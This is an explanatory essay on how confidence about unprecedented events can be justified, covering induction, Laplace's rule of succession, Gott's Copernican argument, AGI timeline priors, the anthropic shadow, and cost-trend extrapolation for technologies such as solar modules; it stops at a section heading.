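# Which kinds of argument can justify confidence about events that have never happened

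## What makes an event unprecedented, and what would justify confidence about it?

An event is unprecedented if nothing fitting the description that matters for the forecast has happened before. The explosion of a nuclear weapon was unprecedented until July 1945, and human extinction still is. Governments, insurers and scientists forecast such events anyway, sometimes with great confidence. They cannot base that confidence on how often the event has happened, so it has to come from an argument. Most of the arguments in use are projections of a trend, comparisons with past cases, inferences from known causes, or appeals to expert judgement. Statisticians and forecasting researchers study how far each kind deserves trust, but philosophers took up the question earlier.

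In *Of Miracles*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, the philosopher David Hume describes an Indian prince who had only known a warm climate and refused to believe the first reports he heard of frost. Hume thought that the prince "reasoned justly", since he had only ever seen liquid water and would need very strong testimony to believe that it could turn hard.

In a note, though, Hume limited what the prince could claim. No Indian had ever observed that water stays liquid in a cold country, so the reports of ice did not contradict the prince's experience. He was justified in doubting them, but not in being certain that they were false. Likewise, the people of Sumatra, who had never seen a Russian winter, could not reasonably be sure whether water would freeze in one. The prince might have guessed by analogy, but Hume expected analogy to mislead him, because water does not harden gradually as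 it cools. At the freezing point it "passes in a moment, from the utmost liquidity to perfect hardness". Hume was probably too quick to dismiss analogy. A prince who had watched a smith cast metal had seen a liquid turn solid as it cooled, and that should have made him at least somewhat more willing to believe in ice.

### Degrees of novelty

Whether ice was unprecedented depended on the observer and the description. Russians saw it every year. The prince had never seen water turn solid, but he had often seen other liquids harden as they cooled. Any event is new if described in enough detail and familiar if described loosely enough, so a forecaster has to pick a description that keeps the features on which the outcome depends. There had been many large explosions before the first nuclear test, but the test also heated the air beyond any temperature in the planet's history, as recounted by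 Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster who writes for the forecasting site Metaculus. The bomb's designers therefore had to ask whether the atmosphere would catch fire, a question they would have missed if they had thought of the test only as a large explosion.

Novelty also comes in degrees. In the mildest case, a known quantity reaches a new value, as when a solar storm is stronger than any on record. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which reviews 67 published claims about how likely various global catastrophes are, describes how researchers deal with such cases. They assume that the sizes of events follow some mathematical distribution, fit it to the smaller events that have happened, and use it to calculate the probability of a larger one.

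An event is more novel when it combines known parts in a new way. No pandemic is known to have started with an influenza virus that scientists had deliberately made more transmissible, but laboratory workers have caught infections from their work, and containment has failed. If the chance of an infection in a given year were 1 in 100, and the chance that it then escaped containment were 1 in 50, the chance of both would be 1 in 5,000. But these inputs are hard to estimate. Beard and colleagues report that two sets of researchers who used the same simple model of this risk reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

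The most unprecedented events involve a new kind of thing, with little record of either the whole or its parts. De Neufville's example is superintelligent AI. Beard and colleagues found that every source they reviewed on the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

The borders between these degrees are not firm. For the prince, a Russian winter was a new value of a familiar quantity, temperature, but the ice it produced was a new kind of thing. A forecaster who looks only at the cause can easily mistake a case like this for a mild one.

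### Confidence as a number

"Probability" has two common meanings. In the frequentist sense, it is how often something happens over many repetitions. In the Bayesian sense, it is a degree of belief, which a person revises using Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. The only observed frequency for an event that has never happened is zero, so its probability usually has to be a degree of belief. This degree of belief isn't arbitrary, but Beard and colleagues point out that when evidence is sparse, the starting belief matters far more than usual because there is little later evidence to correct it.

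Calibration and the Brier score both measure the quality of a person's stated probabilities. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster gives 40 different events a 70% probability each and 28 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 20 happen, the forecaster was overconfident and should have said 50%. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, if a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first two happen, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Their squares are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, which average about 0.047. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

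In a place where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning has perfect calibration but a poor Brier score, because the forecast is the same on wet days and dry days.

Both are averages over many forecasts, and an unprecedented event provides one outcome at most. If a forecaster gives the event a 5% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been foolish, or the odds may have been right and an unlikely event occurred. Evidence of the forecaster's skill has to come from other questions.

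### Four kinds of argument

Suppose the prince's court is planning an expedition to the far north, and the prince wants to know whether the rivers there flow in winter. Nobody the court can ask has ever been anywhere cold.

The court's scholars could try trend extrapolation, which means forecasting a quantity by continuing its past pattern of change. They chill water as far as they can on mountain nights and measure its resistance to flow, which rises by about 30% between 20 and 10 degrees Celsius. If they continue the curve below zero, they will predict a slightly more sluggish river. This forecast is wrong, even though their measurements are sound and the curve fits all of them, because water freezes at a threshold that can't be inferred from the data above it.

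Or they could compare water with other liquids. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. If the scholars list ten liquids that they have seen cool a long way, and seven of these hardened, among them lead, copper and wax, the base rate is 70%. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view, while the inside view works from the details of the case at hand. The base rate depends on which liquids the scholars list. It would be close to 100% for metals alone and, in that climate, close to zero for wines and spirits.

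A mechanism argument infers from known causes or laws what they will produce in new conditions. For this the scholars would need a theory that nobody had in 1748, in which water consists of molecules that attract one another and cooling slows them until the attraction can hold them in place. They could then infer that water, like nearly everything else, turns solid at some temperature. The prince also needs to know which temperature, and that would be much harder to work out.

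Last, the prince could use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or estimates from people with relevant knowledge. He might question a metal founder, a cook and a physician separately, ask each for a probability with reasons, and average the probabilities. None of them has seen ice. The founder knows a great deal about cooling liquids, but the prince is trying to find out whether any of that knowledge applies to water.

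De Neufville describes two ways to forecast an event without a precedent. A forecaster can project a chain of events forward, as a pedestrian does with an oncoming car, or compare the event with similar but more routine ones, such as using the way conventional wars escalate to think about nuclear war. In practice forecasters mix the two. De Neufville puts little confidence in long chains or loose comparisons, though he would still rather make a loose comparison than none.

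### Two published classifications

The division into four kinds is a simplification, and others have divided the arguments differently. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sorted predictions about artificial intelligence by the method behind them, then tested their approach on five well-known cases. Their definition of a prediction covers any statement about the future that could turn out false, including a claim that something is impossible. The six methods they found are causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Their standard example of a non-causal model is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling at a steady pace. People can project this trend without knowing what drives it.

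Beard and colleagues started from catastrophes. Their 67 claims concern 13 kinds of hazard, and they rated each method behind such claims for rigour, for its handling of uncertainty, for how easily a small research group can use it, and for its usefulness to policy. Set against the four kinds of argument, the two schemes line up roughly like this:

| Kind of argument | Armstrong and colleagues | Beard and colleagues, with their rating for rigour |
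|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Non-causal models | Extrapolation and simple "toy" models (low) |
| Comparison with past cases | The outside view | Same group as above (low) |
| Mechanism | Causal models, some philosophical arguments | Fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes (medium); Bayesian networks, which also allow the causes to depend on one another (high to medium); adapted large-scale models, such as climate models (high) |
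| Experts | Expert judgement, non-expert judgement | Individual opinion (low to medium); surveys (medium); averages weighted by skill or reputation (low to medium); structured elicitation (high to medium); prediction markets (medium) |
| None of the four | Other philosophical arguments | Analytical approaches, such as estimating humanity's future from its present place in history (very low) |

The schemes differ most in how they treat expert opinion. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish people who know the field from those who do not, and say that eminence in another field does not help. Beard and colleagues care more about how the researcher gathers and combines the opinions. The difference matters because 45% of the sources in Beard and colleagues' review relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Trends and comparisons are also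 hard to distinguish. Armstrong and colleagues define the outside view as grouping examples as instances of one underlying trend, and note that forecasters rarely justify the grouping.

Armstrong and colleagues call their own scheme loose and note that a single prediction often draws on several methods. Beard and colleagues found no method that was best overall, and they rated every method low on something. Their ratings are informal judgements about how good each method ought to be, not measurements of accuracy, which nobody could ever collect for human extinction.

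### A record, and a reason to think it carries over

How much confidence an argument can support depends on whether that kind of argument has a good record and whether there is reason to think the record carries over to the new case. The scholars' curve for the thickness of water has a very good record, since it would have predicted every measurement between 10 and 20 degrees, but there is no good reason to think that record carries over to the new case.

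The same difficulty arises with expert judgment. One established method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Beard and colleagues consider it a poor fit for unprecedented catastrophes because no such questions exist for them. Researchers could instead test experts on nearer, more ordinary events, but the review found no obvious way to establish how success on those relates to success on distant ones.

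The second question raises the problem of induction. Hume asked what could justify inferring from cases people have observed to cases they have not. Logic alone cannot, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot either, because arguing that induction will keep working because it has worked before relies on induction. Any further rule brought in to justify it would need its own justification. A forecaster who concludes that a method will get this question right because it got a hundred past questions right is making the same kind of inference. Hardly anyone worries about this with ordinary questions, since the next question closely resembles the last hundred, but with an unprecedented event that resemblance is in dispute.

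In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2003) offered a solution that also suggests how to answer the second question. He compared the inference that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius because some do with the inference that all samples of wax melt at 91 degrees because some do. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists readily rely on the first and nobody should rely on the second. The difference lies in the materials. Samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. There are exceptions even among elements, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

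Norton concluded that no universal rule makes inductive inferences good. Each one depends on facts about its own subject or, as he puts it, "All induction is local." If he is right, Hume's problem does not arise in its usual form, because there is no general rule to justify. Norton's view also has a practical benefit. When an inference rests on a rule such as "what has always happened will go on happening", nobody can say how large the risk of error is, but once a forecaster names the fact on which the inference depends, others can check it. The prince's inference depended on the assumption that cold makes no great difference to whether water is liquid. He had never examined that assumption, and watching molten lead solidify as it cooled would have given him reason to suspect it.

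Critics replied that this only moves the difficulty, because the licensing facts themselves need inductive support. Worrall (2010), in *For Universal Rules, Against Induction*, objected that local inductions always involve general principles, and that justifying those principles threatens to bring back the old problem. The philosopher Tom Kelly asked how anyone could have made the first induction, before any licensing fact was available.

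Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, answered that investigators may adopt the fact they need as a provisional hypothesis, but must give up the inference if they cannot later find support for that fact. He argued that following the chain of supporting facts leads only into ordinary science. His example is the perpetual motion machine, which physicists are confident nobody will ever build. Their confidence rests on the conservation of energy. That law is supported by James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of work produces, and by similar findings for falling weights, springs, steam, chemical reactions and electric currents. These results also support one another, so the law does not depend on any single one.

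Philosophers still disagree about whether this solves Hume's problem. The more useful part for forecasting is the requirement that anyone who relies on a record name the fact that makes the new case like the old ones and show the evidence for it. Physicists can often do this. In other fields it may be much harder, and Norton allows that in the early stages of a science the justification may be only partial, because it relies in part on hypotheses that nobody has yet supported.

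## What follows from the bare fact that something has never happened?

Sometimes a forecaster knows only that an event could have happened on many occasions and never did. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what probability such a record alone supports. His example was someone who knows nothing about astronomy and wants the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. The same calculation applies to an event that has never happened.

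### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace assumed that every trial has the same chance *p* of success and that, before any trials, all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are equally likely (a uniform prior). For a given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which averages to 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. Likewise, the probability of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the probability that a run of *n* failures lasts one more trial, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the probability of a success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). The probability that the run lasts *m* more trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of at least one success in those trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

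Suppose engineers have tried for 70 years to build a machine and have always failed. Laplace's rule gives them a 10/81, or 12.3%, chance of succeeding within ten more years. Counting in months makes it 120/961, or 12.5%. But if the count starts 226 years ago, when somebody first sketched the machine, the chance drops to 10/237, or 4.2%. The unit hardly matters once the record is long, because changing it multiplies the past and future counts by the same factor. Changing the start date affects only the past count, and Laplace's rule doesn't determine which date to use.

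### An upper limit from zero cases

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. They often use the rule of three, which says that if an event did not occur in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*. The limit is the probability *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events in *n* cases. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly 3/*n* when *n* is above about 30. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated in advance that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem, there would be 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. Laplace's rule would put the chance for the next patient at about 0.8 per 1,000.

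The rule of three needs no prior, but it assumes that the cases are independent and share the same underlying risk, and that observers would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, and for how long. A two-year trial of any size will miss a harm that takes ten years to appear.

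The main objection is that people read the limit as an estimate. Regulators tell drug companies to use it to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The limit is also very loose when the record is short. For the engineers' 70 years, it is about 4.3% a year, or roughly 35% over the next decade.

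### Gott's argument from age

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last from its age alone. He assumed that an observer does not arrive at a special time, and so is equally likely to arrive at any point in the thing's life. The observer then has a 50% chance of arriving in the middle half, where the future is between a third and three times as long as the past. More generally, the chance that the future is at least *Y* times as long as the past is 1/(1 + *Y*). The future has a 95% chance of being between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

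Gott first made the argument at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves quotes the story in a critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). Gott also applied the same argument to *Homo sapiens*, which is about 200,000 years old, and calculated a 95% chance that it will die out between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years from now.

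Gott's formula gives a 12.5% chance that the engineers' run of failures ends within ten years. Laplace's rule approaches the same figure as the trials get shorter.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that Gott's reasoning holds only while the observer does not know the age. About half the dogs in any large group are in the first half of their lives, but this does not mean that a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Once the observer knows the age, the forecast depends on what they already believed about lifespans, with those shorter than the present age ruled out.

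In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. All six were dead by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

Gott tested the 95% formula on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993 and reported a success rate of 94.55% in *Space Longevity*, with one case still open. The match is impressive, but Caves agrees that the formula works for a group chosen without regard to age. He objects to forecasts for a single case of known age, such as Gott's for the Wall and for humanity, and the test does not address that objection.

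Caves found that such forecasts are sound on one condition, that the prior probability of a total duration *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². This is the only prior that favours no particular time scale. Laplace's uniform prior has nearly this shape when written as a distribution of waiting times, which is why the two methods agree. Caves concluded that Gott's rule is the best bet for someone who can identify no relevant time scale, but that people can identify one for most things, especially human institutions.

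### Repairing Laplace's rule for a new technology

Forecasters of a new technology know that hard research projects rarely succeed right away, but Laplace's rule doesn't account for this. With no failures on record, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%, so the choice of unit matters when the record is short.

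Davidson (2021) tried to repair Laplace's rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and afterwards heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure by 2020 imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

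Davidson replaced the fixed starting assumption with four choices. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first attempt. If this is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Davidson called *v* the number of virtual successes, and it controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of failure follow. If *v* is 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. If *v* is 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson thought far too large a change. If *v* is 10, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson settled on values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

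To set the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies and research goals, and arrived at a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300. The remaining choices are the start date and what counts as a trial. With *v* at 1 and one trial a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 comes out as follows:

| Count starts in | Laplace's rule (first trial 1/2) | First trial 1/100 | First trial 1/300 | First trial 1/1,000 |
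|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The start date matters much less when the first-trial probability is low, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from a few more decades of failure.

Davidson then tried other definitions of a trial. Counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial raised the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system raised it to 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so many trials would fall before 2036. Davidson averaged across the versions, assigned an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and reached about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

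These numbers date from 2021 and left out everything people knew at the time about how capable AI systems were. The method avoids the absurd 50%, but only by comparing AGI with past technologies, and Davidson considered all the arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak. Davidson also found that the failures so far were not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. A forecaster who puts the chance well below 5% must have expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

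A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide from the research group Epoch AI, objected that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had partly anticipated this objection by also modeling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. This model and the trial-based one give very different chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their yearly chances differ by less than a factor of two. That makes the artificial trials less worrying, though the first-trial probability is still a guess.

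### Events that nobody has listed

So far the forecaster has been able to name the event. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, took up the harder case of a kind of thing that nobody has thought of. A naturalist in unfamiliar country who has no idea of a giant panda cannot assign a probability to meeting one, but can still estimate the chance that the next animal will be of a new species.

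The usual way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and his wartime statistical assistant, I. J. Good. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a naturalist has made 200 sightings of 30 species, eight of them seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 8/200, or 4%. This works because if we set aside each sighting in turn, the other 199 include the same species in all but eight cases, so 4% of the sightings would have been of a new species if they had come last.

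Zabell's main subject was an older rule that the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 without much justification. It works like drawing from an urn that starts with a single black ball. If the black ball is drawn, it goes back with a ball of a new colour, and if a coloured ball is drawn, it goes back with another of the same colour. After *N* draws the urn holds *N* + 1 balls, only one of them black, so the chance of a new colour is 1/(*N* + 1). After the naturalist's 200 sightings that would be only 0.5%, but the black ball can also have more weight than the others, which makes it more likely to be drawn. A weight of about ten would fit a record of 30 species in 200 sightings and make the chance of a new one nearly 5%, close to the Good-Turing figure.

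Zabell showed that De Morgan's rule is less arbitrary than it looks. Although people can't have beliefs about species they have never imagined, they can have beliefs about the pattern of frequencies, such as how common the most common species is likely to be. If only this pattern matters, and not the order of the sightings, the natural way to express ignorance leads to De Morgan's rule.

The assumption about order is a serious restriction. It is reasonable for animals in a stable forest, but less so for disasters, because people keep inventing things that can go wrong. Even where the assumption holds, the method gives only the chance of something new, not what it will be or how much harm it will do.

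### Records that only survivors can read

Some events could not appear in anyone's records because they would have left nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that forecasters who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

Suppose each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The probability that a period has no eruption is 0.5, and the probability that it has one that people survive is 0.05. Eruptions therefore occur in 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, of the periods that people live through. Survivors would typically find a record that understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. If every eruption were fatal, they would always find a record with no eruptions, and Ćirković and his co-authors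 concluded that such a record deserves no confidence.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepted the arithmetic but disagreed with the conclusion, pointing out that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Suppose a record of 11 periods contains one eruption, and the true rate is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and his co-authors had in mind. Together the two facts still favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. A coin that came up heads once in 11 flips would favour a 1-in-11 chance of heads over a fair coin by exactly the same odds. Once people know how many eruptions there were, their survival is no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

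Thomas also imagined a Martian who was never in danger and who studies the Earth's record. Only the Martian could have found a fatal eruption, but the Martian and the Earthling have the same evidence about volcanoes and should draw the same conclusion. Survivorship bias does occur in other settings. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack before 100. If the researcher had chosen the same people at random in their youth, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

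One step in Thomas's argument is open to dispute because the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions. Some philosophers think that a person should reason as if they did not yet know which of those people they were. Learning which one they were would then be evidence for histories with few people, and the comparison with the coin would no longer hold. Thomas replied that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on answering such a strange question, while admitting that others would disagree. The reply seems right, since otherwise even a coin flip would need special treatment whenever its result affected how many people were later born.

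If so, humanity's long survival is evidence about natural hazards. Thomas reports a calculation in which humanity is about a million times more likely to survive 200,000 years if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. The calculation deliberately excludes dangers that people have created. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century, so almost all of those 200,000 years provide no evidence about whether humanity can survive them.

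## How far can a trend be projected, and how fast does the error grow?

Even when an event has never happened, forecasters often have data on a related quantity that has been changing for years. They can extrapolate the trend to estimate where that quantity will be in ten or twenty more years, but the estimate is of little use without some idea of how wrong it is likely to be. Researchers have studied these errors closely for technology costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year in the records, they forecast later costs using only the earlier data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

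### A random walk with drift

Costs tend to change by percentages, so Farmer and Lafond worked with logarithms. A fall of 0.1 in the natural logarithm of a cost is a fall of about 10%. In their model, a random walk with drift, the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average yearly change over the last *m* years.

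Suppose a battery cost $100 fifteen years ago and costs $22 now. The natural logarithm of its cost has fallen by about 1.5, or 0.1 a year. Twenty more years at that rate would lower it by another 2, bringing the cost to about $3.

An older practice is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of all past costs, which treats an expensive year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk, each shock is permanent, because next year's change starts from this year's cost. Errors therefore build up the further ahead the forecast goes.

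They come from two places. Over a horizon of *τ* years there will be *τ* new shocks, each with variance *K*². If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to *K*²*τ*. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* noisy yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the drift by *τ*, which multiplies this variance by *τ*². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the variance of the whole error is

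*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

With *K* = 0.1 and *m* = 15, the bracket is 6.7 at five years and 46.7 at twenty. The standard error, which is *K* times the square root of the bracket, is 0.26 at five years and 0.68 at twenty. These errors correspond to factors of about 1.3 and 2 in cost. With a battery forecast of $3, there would therefore be about a two-in-three chance that the true cost is between $1.50 and $6.

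New shocks and the mistake in the estimated drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the horizon is as long as the record. At shorter horizons the shocks matter more, and the standard error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. At much longer horizons the mistake in the drift matters more, and the standard error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. A longer record reduces only the error from the drift.

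### What the hindcasts found

Most of the cost records were short, so Farmer and Lafond estimated each technology's drift from just five yearly changes. They then made 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise, which let them pool milk, whose cost hardly fluctuates, with DNA sequencing, whose cost fluctuates a lot.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelated shocks, meaning that an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. A model in which 0.63 of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. However, they chose 0.63 because it reproduced the errors. Estimates taken directly from the cost records averaged only about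 0.25, so the higher figure may compensate for something else the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time.

For a technology with *K* = 0.1 and 15 years of data, the correction changes one standard error, expressed as a factor, as follows:

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Autocorrelated shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 5.2 |

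Few of the technologies had records long enough to test anything like the last row.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to the 16 that they could test properly, as one would expect if each technology had a constant drift. But at horizons beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They also found that technologies with faster progress had noisier costs, so the steepest trends are the hardest to project precisely.

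### Solar panels, coal and nuclear power

Farmer and Lafond also published a real forecast of solar module prices. A module that produces one watt in full sunlight cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. From 33 yearly changes they estimated a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15, and they put the probability that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. For 2026, their formula gives a central forecast of about $0.22 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from $0.04 to $1.20.

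The cheapest common type of solar module in Europe averaged $0.132 per watt in October 2026, according to *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). A benchmark for Chinese exports stood at $0.109 in late July, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). General inflation since 2013 has been roughly 40%, so these prices are about 9 and 8 cents in 2013 dollars. Prices fell faster than the central forecast, but ended only a little more than one standard error below it. This is weak evidence for the error formula, because the forecast range, from 4 cents to $1.20, was wide enough to include most plausible prices.

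The comparison also depends on which price is used. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives European prices for early 2026 that range from $0.07 for low-cost modules to $0.25 for two-sided ones. Even the highest of these is below the central forecast after adjusting for inflation. But the report says that Chinese manufacturers, with too many factories and weak demand abroad, had been selling modules close to or below cost, so part of the fall may not last. There is also no single consistent price series to check the forecast against. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* joins three sources and relies on European benchmark prices from 2010 onwards, whereas Farmer and Lafond used averages from consulting firms.

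Other ways of making electricity had very different cost trends. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting direction. Nuclear power in the United States became two or three times as expensive. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical solar panels flew on a satellite in 1958. A forecaster in 1960 could not have used trend extrapolation to predict that solar power would become thousands of times cheaper and nuclear power would not, because technologies that new have no cost record to extrapolate.

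### Does cost fall with time or with production?

Farmer and Lafond's method is a general form of Moore's law, in which a cost falls at a steady percentage rate over time. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. Under Wright's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and for solar modules that percentage has been about 23%.

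In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues ran hindcasts of both laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Nagy and colleagues compared a larger set of formulas in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond report that the two laws roughly tied for first place. An earlier study by Alberth (2008) found Wright's law far superior.

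Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall every two years. Irregular years make little difference because cumulative production smooths them out. When annual production grows by about 10% a year, its growth rate fluctuates more than four times as much as that of cumulative production. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues found that Moore's law implied a yearly fall of 0.1213 in the logarithm of the cost, and Wright's law a fall of 0.1209.

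Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. Suppose manufacturers have made 100 units and from now on make 20 a year. Total output takes five years to double, then ten years to double again, then twenty. Progress therefore slows sharply under Wright's law, which ties it to total output, but continues at the same rate under Moore's law, which ties it to time.

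This matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology to make it cheaper. Under Wright's law, extra production should lower the cost sooner, provided that production is what lowers it. Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established this, since cheaper products also sell more and cost could be driving production. They also cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Because the two laws agreed in nearly all the past cases, their good record there is little help in choosing between them when they disagree.

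### Breaks and ceilings

Any extrapolation fails if the trend changes. The cost of building coal-fired power stations, for example, fell for a long time, then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond did not include such structural breaks in their model, but their cost records contain several, so the errors they measured already reflect them. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, though a worse break than those in their data could still occur. Solar power may be going through a break now. Electricity from new large solar plants cost 89% less in 2025 than in 2010, but Dardour and colleagues found almost no change after 2023, and they expect slower declines up to 2035.

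A trend can also run into a limit. Many quantities grow exponentially at first and then level off, which gives an S-curve. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the percentage by which a quantity is below a pure exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10%.

If measurements are accurate only to within 10%, a forecaster has little chance of noticing that growth has a ceiling until the quantity is about a tenth of the way there. Before then, a ceiling of 100 and a ceiling of 1,000 would fit the data equally well. This leaves little time to revise the forecast, because a quantity that began by doubling every year takes only about three years to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half.

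Facts from outside the data often show where a ceiling lies better than the data do. Coal plants convert about a third of the energy in their fuel into electricity. Farmer and Lafond point out that even a spectacular improvement could at most double this share, a gain that solar modules have typically made in seven or eight years.

They also projected the growth of solar energy, without an error estimate, and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. That projection will be far too high, since solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is less than half of all energy use. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. Solar's share of world energy cannot keep doubling for long because it cannot exceed 100%, while the cost of a module can keep halving for a long time.

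### Trends that happened to last

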